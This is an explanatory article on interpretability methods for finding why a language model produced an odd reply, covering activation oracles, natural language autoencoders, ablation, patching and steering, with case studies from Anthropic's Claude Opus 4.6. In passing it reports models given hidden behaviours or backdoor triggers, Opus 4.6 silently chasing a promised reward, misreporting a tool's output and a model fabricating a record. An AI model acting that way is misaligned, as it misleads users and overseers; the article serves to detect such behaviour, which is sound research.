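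inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Goodfire's test had also left out an expert that is always on. Including it raises the share of active neurons that its method keeps from about 8 to 18 per cent.

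This reply weakens the claim that a model uses few neurons at a time, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function. Even if each one does, 286,000 neurons per token are too many for anyone to read, so an investigator would still have to narrow them down by comparing an odd reply with an ordinary one, or a model before and after training.

Neurons are convenient for the second comparison because both versions of the model already have them, so researchers don't need to train an SAE. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers had again altered these models on purpose. In other tests, steering models through neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse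 at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Both approaches may be useful. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably store many overlapping concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, neurons would be a good guide to what each MLP adds, but reading what has accumulated in the residual stream would still require a way to separate overlapping directions.

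Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on safety work, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding these causes often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A list of features or neurons gives only pieces of the answer, which the investigator still has to fit together.

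## Having a language model describe an activation in words

A second language model can do some of this fitting together. Researchers have trained models to take an activation as part of their input and write about it in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle answers a question about the activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it without being given a question. Their outputs are much easier to read than a list of features, but some of what they write is made up.

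### Asking an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train it to answer questions about the original's activations. To ask about three activations from layer 18, an investigator writes a prompt containing the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one recorded activation to the residual stream at each placeholder. If $h$ is the vector already there and $v$ is the recorded activation, the new vector is

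$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v$ but gives it the same length as $h$. Suppose $h$ is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (6, 8, 0), which is ten times the "late at night" direction from the earlier examples. Scaled to length 5, $v$ becomes (3, 4, 0), and adding this to $h$ gives the placeholder's new vector, (3, 7, 4). The oracle's remaining layers then process this vector along with the words of the question.

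The oracle learns from questions with known answers. Some are about conversations in which a system prompt told the assistant to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, which can use any text, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

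Oracles can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations.

### When the question suggests the answer

An oracle is a capable language model, so it can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. If an investigator asks whether Claude represented the user as tired, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes tiredness seem likely.

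*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores of oracles trained for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10 points in either direction. One example was the change from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which contains a possible answer. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently explained that users choose "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds, a theory about memorable brand names that had nothing to do with the conversation. The researchers had used only one narrow set of questions for this stage of training, which probably made both problems worse.

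A correct answer may still tell an investigator nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the conversation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle infers roughly what the nearby text was and bases its answer on that. The paper also found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles made up details when prompted to be specific.

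Some poor results come from the way researchers score the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the activation. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle was right only half the time, no better than guessing. But it generally gave "Yes" a higher score relative to "No" when the model had been sycophantic, with an AUROC of 0.83. An investigator should therefore compare the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" for the odd reply with those for some ordinary replies, instead of relying on the oracle's one-word answer.

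Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. In their version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of cases reached that level of agreement. Repetition won't do much to correct for a leading question, since the question is the same all ten times.

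### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA describes an activation without using questions, which could be leading. The method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study, which supplies the activations and doesn't change. The second, the describing model, turns an activation into text. The third, the rebuilding model, tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

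The describing model has a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short pieces of text about a vector. The software rescales the activation and inserts it in place of one token's starting vector, and the model then writes its description. The rebuilding model has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a final linear step turns its vector at the last token into a copy of the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the copy, both models train to reduce the reconstruction loss:

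$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{average}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

This is the same squared error as in a sparse autoencoder, but the information has to pass through text instead of a list of feature strengths.

To make the loss easier to interpret, researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

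$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathrm{average}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1, and one no better than the average would score 0.

Without preparation, the describing model writes nonsense, because it has not been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut passages off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The describing model learns to write the summary from the activation, while the rebuilding model learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are educated guesses, and the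 NLA may inherit their biases.

Reinforcement learning then improves on the summaries. The describing model writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. The average is 0.20, so training makes the fourth description more likely and the first two less likely. The rebuilding model trains on the new descriptions at the same time, and a penalty keeps the describing model from moving too far from its warm start. By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models had reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more training than the last.

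### Why a false description can work

The reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. If the describing model wrote "breakfast" whenever an activation represented late at night, and the rebuilding model had learned to reconstruct that activation from "breakfast", the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was wrong every time. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

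Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions before giving them to the rebuilding model. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The NLAs therefore don't seem to hide much information in the exact wording or order. Removing contradictions or cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but these changes also remove plainly stated information.

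These tests wouldn't detect the "breakfast" code, because the French word for breakfast would work just as well. Other evidence suggests that this kind of code is uncommon. The descriptions mostly agreed with the active SAE features, although the features were often too broad to confirm a specific claim. Researchers have also edited descriptions, turned them back into activations and used the difference to steer the model with some success.

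The descriptions became more informative during training, though the gain was small on some tests. For example, graders who used the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions to classify texts improved from 83 to 86 per cent. The quality of the writing in the descriptions steadily declined over the same period.

### What NLAs get wrong

Confabulation is common. In one example from Anthropic, the NLA's description of a couplet about a man and a carrot included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

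To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to ordinary passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against each passage and judged whether they were true. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

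In the NLA's descriptions of the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that appeared at several tokens were also more likely to be true. This may partly reflect the previous finding, since themes are more likely than details to recur. Neighbouring activations also have much in common, so ten similar descriptions aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

They also tried using the rebuilding model to check claims, by deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim about a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, and individual results varied too much for this to be a reliable test of a single claim.

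Researchers still disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open-weight models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models, the passage contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. These figures include claims that the passage doesn't settle either way, so they don't measure how many claims were false. The two teams' results could differ because they used different models or because they judged the claims differently.

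The same descriptions were surprisingly useful. A judge who saw only a description and ten possible continuations of the passage picked the real one at least 96 per cent of the time. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the passage gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the text as being about someone's real name, but offered the wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A wrong name may still help the rebuilding model, because it indicates that the text contains a name.

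### Attempts to reduce confabulation

The usual method rewards a description for leading to one good guess at the activation, which can undervalue partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but it doesn't improve the best single guess, because the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, instead rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. Compared with the researchers' own standard NLAs, it reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 per cent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 per cent for Apertus, though these were still most of the claims.

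A more direct approach is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another language model check descriptions against the text. Checking throughout training reduced the NLA's false claims, but mainly by making its descriptions vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained with the checker throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting". Using the checker for just the last 50 training steps made the claims more accurate and lost much less detail.

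Bazzani and Mossing also found that all their test scores improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One of the scores that fell measured whether a description mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The later training may have replaced useful information about the model's reasoning with details that were more helpful for rebuilding the activation. An investigator choosing between two NLAs should therefore test them on similar known cases instead of choosing the one with the higher FVE.

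### Claims about the model itself

The studies of confabulation could check only claims about the input text. An investigator can check a claim that the user is exhausted by looking for signs of exhaustion in the conversation, but can't use the text to check a claim that the model wants to end the conversation politely. Investigators usually use an NLA to get claims about the model, and nobody knows whether these are more or less reliable than claims about the text.

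The describing model may draw conclusions of its own. Given an activation that represents night and alcohol, for example, it might write that the user is drinking alone, even if the original model never represented this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the describing model makes fewer such additions because it sees only one activation and not the whole conversation, but they can't rule them out. They also can't trace a claim in the description to a particular part of the activation.

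An NLA may also leave out something important. Some information in an activation may be impossible for a language model to put into words, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model. As with SAE features, a concept's absence from the description is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent from the activation.

Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing a claim about the model itself. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside one of the wrong options, then removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the wrong answer. A judge tried to work this out from the NLA's description. The judge's results didn't improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of the researchers' improvements to the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about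 what the model would have done without the mark. If so, even a perfect description of an activation might not explain what caused a reply.

### What an NLA costs

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing one layer's activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start.

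Outside investigators can avoid much of this cost by using the NLAs Anthropic has released. These may also work on modified versions of the models they were trained for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to lightly fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

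Another way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works for information that persists. When Qwen had made up a record it couldn't look up, descriptions of averaged activations revealed the fabrication more often than descriptions of single ones, unless the stretch was longer than the made-up passage. Averaging worked badly for the secret word, which appeared mostly in descriptions from the start of the assistant's turn. For Claude's bedtime remarks, averaging might reveal a growing sense that the conversation was ending, but it could hide a brief reaction to one message.

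### Rules for reading a description

Suppose an investigator had an NLA for the version of Claude that told a user to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning. The evidence so far suggests the following rules:

1. As with lens readings, choose the tokens in advance and compare the descriptions with those from similar conversations without the remark.
2. Take several descriptions at each of several neighbouring tokens and look for themes that recur. Give little weight to a name, quotation or number, especially if it appears only once.
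3. Compare the claims with the conversation, but don't automatically discard the false ones. If the descriptions repeatedly mention late at night, the NLA may be confabulating, or Claude may have been wrong about the time. The second possibility would help to explain the remark.
4. Use an oracle only after reading the NLA's descriptions, if at all. Ask an open question first, then ask about tiredness and about some unlikely alternative, such as hunger, to see whether the oracle agrees with any suggestion.
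5. Test the best explanation as you would a self-report. If it is the late hour, change the hour in the conversation, or remove its representation from the activations, and sample again.

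## Testing whether an internal state causes the reply

A lens, a probe or an NLA may show that Claude represented a late hour just before it told someone to go to bed. To find out whether that representation caused the remark, an investigator has to change the representation while the model is running and see whether the reply changes. The main ways to do this are removing part of an activation (ablation), replacing it with an activation from another run (patching) and steering.

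### A quotient that the answer doesn't read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clear example of a reading that is accurate but misleading. They trained small models to convert a number to another base and return one of its digits. If $N$ is the number, $B$ is the base and $D$ is the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

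The models were asked for the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$. For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so its base-16 digit at position 1 is 15. The obvious method is to divide $N$ by $B^D$, drop the fraction and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. The models answered 99.83 per cent of new questions correctly, and linear probes suggested that they used this method. At the token for $D$, a probe's readings accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in $N/B^D$.

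If the models passed this quotient on to the answer, changing it should change the answer. Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from the $D$ token through attention with what those positions would have read in a different question. When the other question had a different $N$ or $B$, and so a different quotient, every answer stayed the same. When it had a different $D$, 99.84 per cent of the answers switched to the correct answer for the other question. The answer positions were therefore using the $D$ token only to determine which digit to return.

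Much of the quotient could also be read from the networks before any training, so finding it after training was weak evidence that they had learned to calculate it. But the experiment covers only one route through the network, and the models may still compute something like the quotient at the answer positions.

A language model can choose a wrong answer even when a probe can read the right one from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a last-layer probe on questions where a model had chosen the wrong answer from a set of candidates. The probe found the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in an image model that counts objects. Some middle-layer activations influenced the count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. An investigator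 who intervenes only where a probe works well may therefore miss the cause.

### Removing part of an activation

To ablate a direction $w$ of length 1, researchers subtract the activation's reading along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers can ablate an internal state by setting its reading to zero or to its average over many texts. Using the average is often less disruptive. They then sample new replies and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the ablation.

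Removing almost anything could disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the result with that of removing something unrelated but equally large. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested small models on matching brackets and on tracking whether a count is odd or even (parity). Removing the direction found by a probe lowered accuracy by 19 to 69 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of model. Control changes of the same size lowered it by less than 0.01 points.

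When an ablation has no effect, the investigator first has to check that it removed the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to remove yes/no information from a model. After the ablation at layer 24, the information was still almost perfectly readable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. Unchanged behaviour would not have shown whether the model used it, and the paper draws no causal conclusion. An investigator can train a new probe after each ablation and keep removing directions until no probe works, but Barez and colleagues warn that this can also damage other concepts.

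A large change in a probe's reading doesn't show that an ablation affected the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the 16 SAE features most aligned with a probe for truth. This changed the probe's reading a lot, but changed the model's answers much less than removing features that the model also used did.

For the bedtime remarks, an investigator could remove the "late at night" direction and then ask Claude what time of day it is. If Claude still says it is late, the ablation has failed. If Claude stops saying so but still tells the user to get some rest, the late hour is a less likely cause. The investigator should also check that unrelated replies stay the same. If they change too, any change in the bedtime remarks may only reflect a general disruption of the model.

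### Swapping in an activation from another conversation

An ablation can show that a part of the network matters without showing what information it carries. When Darade and Thorat stopped the answer positions from reading the $D$ token at all, accuracy fell to 32 per cent. The same drop would have been just as likely if the token supplied the quotient. Only patching showed that it supplied the position of the digit.

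Patching needs two closely matched inputs. Suppose an investigator has two copies of a conversation, one in which the user mentions that it is 11:30 at night and another in which it is 8:30 in the morning. The investigator records an activation from the night version, inserts it at the same layer and token in the morning version, and lets the model continue. The outcome could be the score of "rest" minus the score of some other word that might begin the reply. If $M$ is this outcome, the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

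$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{morning}}}{M_{\text{night}} - M_{\text{morning}}}$$

If the score were 3 at night, −1 in the morning and 2 after patching, the recovery would be 3/4. Recovery can be above 1 or below 0, and it becomes unstable when the night and morning scores are close.

The control is a patch from a conversation that has the same time of day but differs in some other way, and it should change nothing. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, used controls of this kind on small models that add long numbers. Patches that switched a carry (the 1 that moves to the next column) changed exactly the digit that depended on it, while patches from sums with the same carry left that digit unchanged.

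A mechanism can also fit the examples that suggested it but fail on others. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a stricter test on a model that adds three-digit numbers. The researcher settled on a list of candidate mechanisms before testing them on new sums. Some failed the test, which required each patch to work in both directions and leave the unrelated digits unchanged.

### Adding a direction

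Steering doesn't need a second conversation, but it is easier to overdo. If it is strong enough to make the model produce gibberish, the bedtime advice will stop whether or not the internal state caused it. Investigators should therefore try several strengths, check that the replies still make sense, and compare the results with those from random directions of the same length.

Steering can also create a behaviour that had a different cause in the original conversation. If adding a "late at night" representation makes Claude recommend sleep, the representation can cause that remark. To find out whether it caused the remark Claude made at 8:30 in the morning, the investigator would have to subtract it from the activations in that conversation and see whether the remark goes away.

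### Steering with an edited description

An NLA offers a way to build a steering direction by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the NLA's description of an activation, change a few words and give both versions to the rebuilding model. Subtracting the original's rebuilt activation from the edited one's gives a direction, Δ. They then add it to the real activation at a chosen strength α:

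$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The researchers first tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model only at the line break.

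The edit worked about half the time. At higher strengths "rabbit" disappeared, but fewer than 80 per cent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The Opus NLA may have read a layer where the plan had less influence.

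In the second experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of the symbol that closed the reward instruction. They averaged the directions from five descriptions and steered with the average at that symbol, repeating the procedure ten times. This produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random direction did, and every answer was still a number.

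The reward edit is stronger evidence than the couplet edit that the NLA had described something the model used. In the couplet, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the direction might have made that word more likely even if the model had no plan. The word "penalty" doesn't name an odd number, so for the edit to work, the model had to use the changed information about the reward when choosing its answer.

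Another possible explanation is that the edit weakened the influence of the system prompt, leaving the model to do what the user had asked. A random direction isn't a full control for this, because it may not disturb the information about the reward. Replacing "reward" with a neutral word, such as "mention", would be a better test. If that produced as many odd answers, the idea of a penalty probably wasn't responsible.

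The share of even answers also changed with the size of the promised reward and with small details of the prompt and the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public API. The result therefore supports the NLA's description in this one setting, but is weak evidence of how Claude usually responds to rewards.

### Attribution graphs

A conversation can activate thousands of features, and testing them one at a time would take too long. An attribution graph estimates how the features influenced each other and a chosen output token. Barez and colleagues describe a version called Circuit Tracer, which replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature in these transcoders reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to it at that layer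 and later ones.

For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$, the strength of the link is

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \, v_t^{\top} J_\ell \, u_{s,\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's strength, $u_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$ per unit of strength, $J_\ell$ carries that vector forward to the target's layer and token, and $v_t$ is the direction the target reads. Suppose a "late at night" feature has a strength of 4, and each unit raises the input of a "user should rest" feature by 0.3 through one layer and by 0.2 through another. The link has a strength of 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. Researchers calculate these links back from the output token and discard the weak ones to get a readable diagram.

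The strengths are estimates, partly because transcoders only approximate the MLPs and miss some of the computation. Circuit Tracer also keeps the attention patterns fixed at their original values, so the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention selected that token or how attention would have changed without the source feature.

Even if we know a link's exact strength, we can't predict from that alone what would happen if the source were removed. Suppose the "user should rest" feature switches on only when its total input is above 1, and one link contributes 2. If the total input is 5, removing that link leaves 3, and the feature stays on. If the total input is 2.5, removing it leaves 0.5, and the feature switches off.

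An attribution graph is therefore most useful for choosing which features to ablate or steer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used one to check an NLA's explanation of why Claude had ignored a tool's output. This adds evidence from a different method, but both results are still estimates until someone tests them by intervening on the model.

### Why a model stops repeating a word

Certain language models, when asked to repeat one word over and over, eventually produce unrelated text. One Llama model went from repeating "poem" to describing the Industrial Revolution in the United States. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to attention sinks. A sink is a token, normally the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. Models can direct attention to it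 harmlessly, and they seem to need it to write fluently.

Llama 2 creates its attention sink in two steps. In the first layer, attention mostly goes to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which makes its activation recognisably different. In an early MLP, one or two neurons respond to this difference by adding a very large vector, which attracts attention in later layers.

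Long repetition interferes with the first step because attention produces a weighted average of the tokens it reads. If ten ordinary tokens come before the repeated word and every token receives equal attention, the word makes up half of the average after ten repetitions and 99 per cent after 990. The result for the latest copy is then almost the same as if the word were alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the two become indistinguishable as repetitions increase. The neurons then respond to the repeated words as well, creating many sinks instead of one.

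Ablation supports this account. The activations of repeated words grew until they were about as large as the first token's, and setting the responsible neurons to zero greatly reduced both. Zeroing them would also remove the sink the model needs, so Yona and colleagues repaired the model by recording the neuron's value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and using that value for every later token. In their example, the repaired model kept repeating "company" as instructed.

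The repair had little effect on five standard benchmarks. Changes in Llama 2's scores ranged from −0.18 to +0.97 points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The largest drop was 1.83 points, for Llama 1 on a test of truthfulness.

The evidence about the activations is stronger than the evidence about the replies. Yona and colleagues show examples of repaired output but don't report how often the repair works. Some repeated words, including "dust", didn't create sinks in Llama 2, and the details of the first step were specific to that model. Still, the explanation led to a targeted change that worked in their examples. A lens or an NLA could easily miss this kind of cause, because it depends on the size of an activation rather than on any concept it represents.

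### How a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention can push a model into a state that no real conversation would produce, and its reply may then show only how a damaged model behaves. Investigators can reduce this risk by using values from real runs and keeping changes within the normal range, as activation capping does. The choice of replacement can still affect the result. Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 components in a model that adds five-digit numbers, and replaced the others' activations. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy when the replacements were averages, but only 62 per cent when they came from other sums. When they kept a random set of 48 components instead, the model retained none of its accuracy with either replacement, so the chosen components clearly mattered.

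Patching along a direction can also activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the reply but normally plays no role in it. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a debate about it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks the hour, but no later layer uses it. The second makes "sleep" more likely, but it is zero in both conversations. The night activation is (4, 0) and the morning activation is (0, 0). Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the night reading is about 2.8 and the morning reading is 0, so patching the night reading into the morning conversation changes the morning activation to about (2, 2). "Sleep" becomes more likely because the second number has changed, although the hour never changes that number in a real conversation.

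In this example, patching the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it would give (4, 0), which has no effect on "sleep". Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control a model. That defence is reasonable when the aim is control, but it is less help to someone who wants to know why Claude gave a particular reply, because a dormant pathway can't have caused it.

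When an investigator changes one component, others may compensate, making its effect look too small. In Quirke and colleagues' model for adding and subtracting six-digit numbers, several attention heads carried the same information about borrowing from the next column. Patching any one of them had almost no effect, but patching the group changed the digit every time. The researchers had initially left these heads out of their map of the model because each seemed unimportant. With about ten such components restored, the mapped part retained at least 94 per cent of its accuracy on subtraction, while adding ten random components barely helped. Investigators can therefore look for compensation by testing groups of components, as long as they compare each group with random groups of the same size.

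Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues studied a tiny network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms by looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

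A language model might allow fewer alternative explanations, because it uses the same network for many tasks. Training the small networks on more tasks, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. But making them larger increased it, and part of a bigger network that recognised handwritten digits still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't guarantee a single answer either, since several could be equally simple.

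An investigator can sometimes explain a strange reply by ruling out the other plausible causes, without identifying a unique circuit. If a model makes odd remarks about bedtime, and "late at night" and "the conversation is ending" both fit the evidence, the investigator can compare a chat that has just begun at midnight with one that is ending in the morning. Removing each representation separately in both chats would show which one the remark depends on, or whether either is enough.

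## Three investigations from strange reply to likely cause

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic investigated three odd behaviours in it. The model answered English messages in other languages, wrote down a number it had just worked out was wrong, and misreported a tool's output. In each case, researchers read its activations and looked for other evidence about the cause. They don't report ablating, patching or steering the internal states they thought responsible, so the strength of each explanation depends on that other evidence.

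### Russian replies to English messages

Versions of Opus 4.6 saved early in training sometimes answered in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish when the prompt was entirely in English. Outside customers who tried early versions also reported occasional cases of this. In the main published example, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned a mother asleep in the next room and, a few words later, vodka.

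The activations suggested that something before the word "vodka" prompted the Russian reply, although anyone reading the transcript would probably suspect "vodka". Anthropic used a tool that described each activation in words. At "next", it produced "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting", it described the message as "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". Both words come before "vodka", so neither "vodka" nor the Russian reply could have affected these activations.

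Anthropic's system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but it didn't take questions as input. It generated 256 tokens of free text about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published an account of the same investigation, in which they call their tool an NLA. Because both accounts cover the same investigation, their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The researchers next looked at five transcripts, one for each language. They generated a description at every token and counted how often each language was named. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared, so the tool was not just naming foreign languages at random. However, the model had switched language in all five transcripts. Counts from similar messages that it answered in English would show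 whether the early guess about the user's language occurred only in the conversations that went wrong.

A prompt edit gave some independent support. The readings had already shown that the model could represent Russian without the word "vodka", and when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't say how many replies they sampled, and something else in the wording may have affected the result.

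The model seemed to settle on the user's "real" language from very little evidence. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English messages in other languages. To predict which language to use, it would have to detect traces of the original in the translated prompt, such as an unidiomatic phrase, and so would learn to guess the user's language early, as Opus 4.6 appeared to do. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

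That discovery matters because the descriptions alone would be weak evidence. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that were initially trained on entirely implausible descriptions. These NLAs rebuilt activations almost as well as ordinary ones, although 99.3 per cent of their statements were implausible.

Anthropic made its describing model from an early version of Opus 4.6. If that version had already trained on the faulty pairs, the describing model might itself tend to mistake ordinary English for translated Russian. The Russia feature is a useful check because a sparse autoencoder doesn't write text, so it can't make this mistake in the same way. The faulty data are a better check because finding them in the training set doesn't depend on the accuracy of any reading of the activations.

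Anthropic says in its public summary that the training data "caused" the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the data corroborated their hypothesis, a weaker claim that fits the published evidence better. They don't report how many faulty pairs there were or whether a model trained without those pairs stopped switching.

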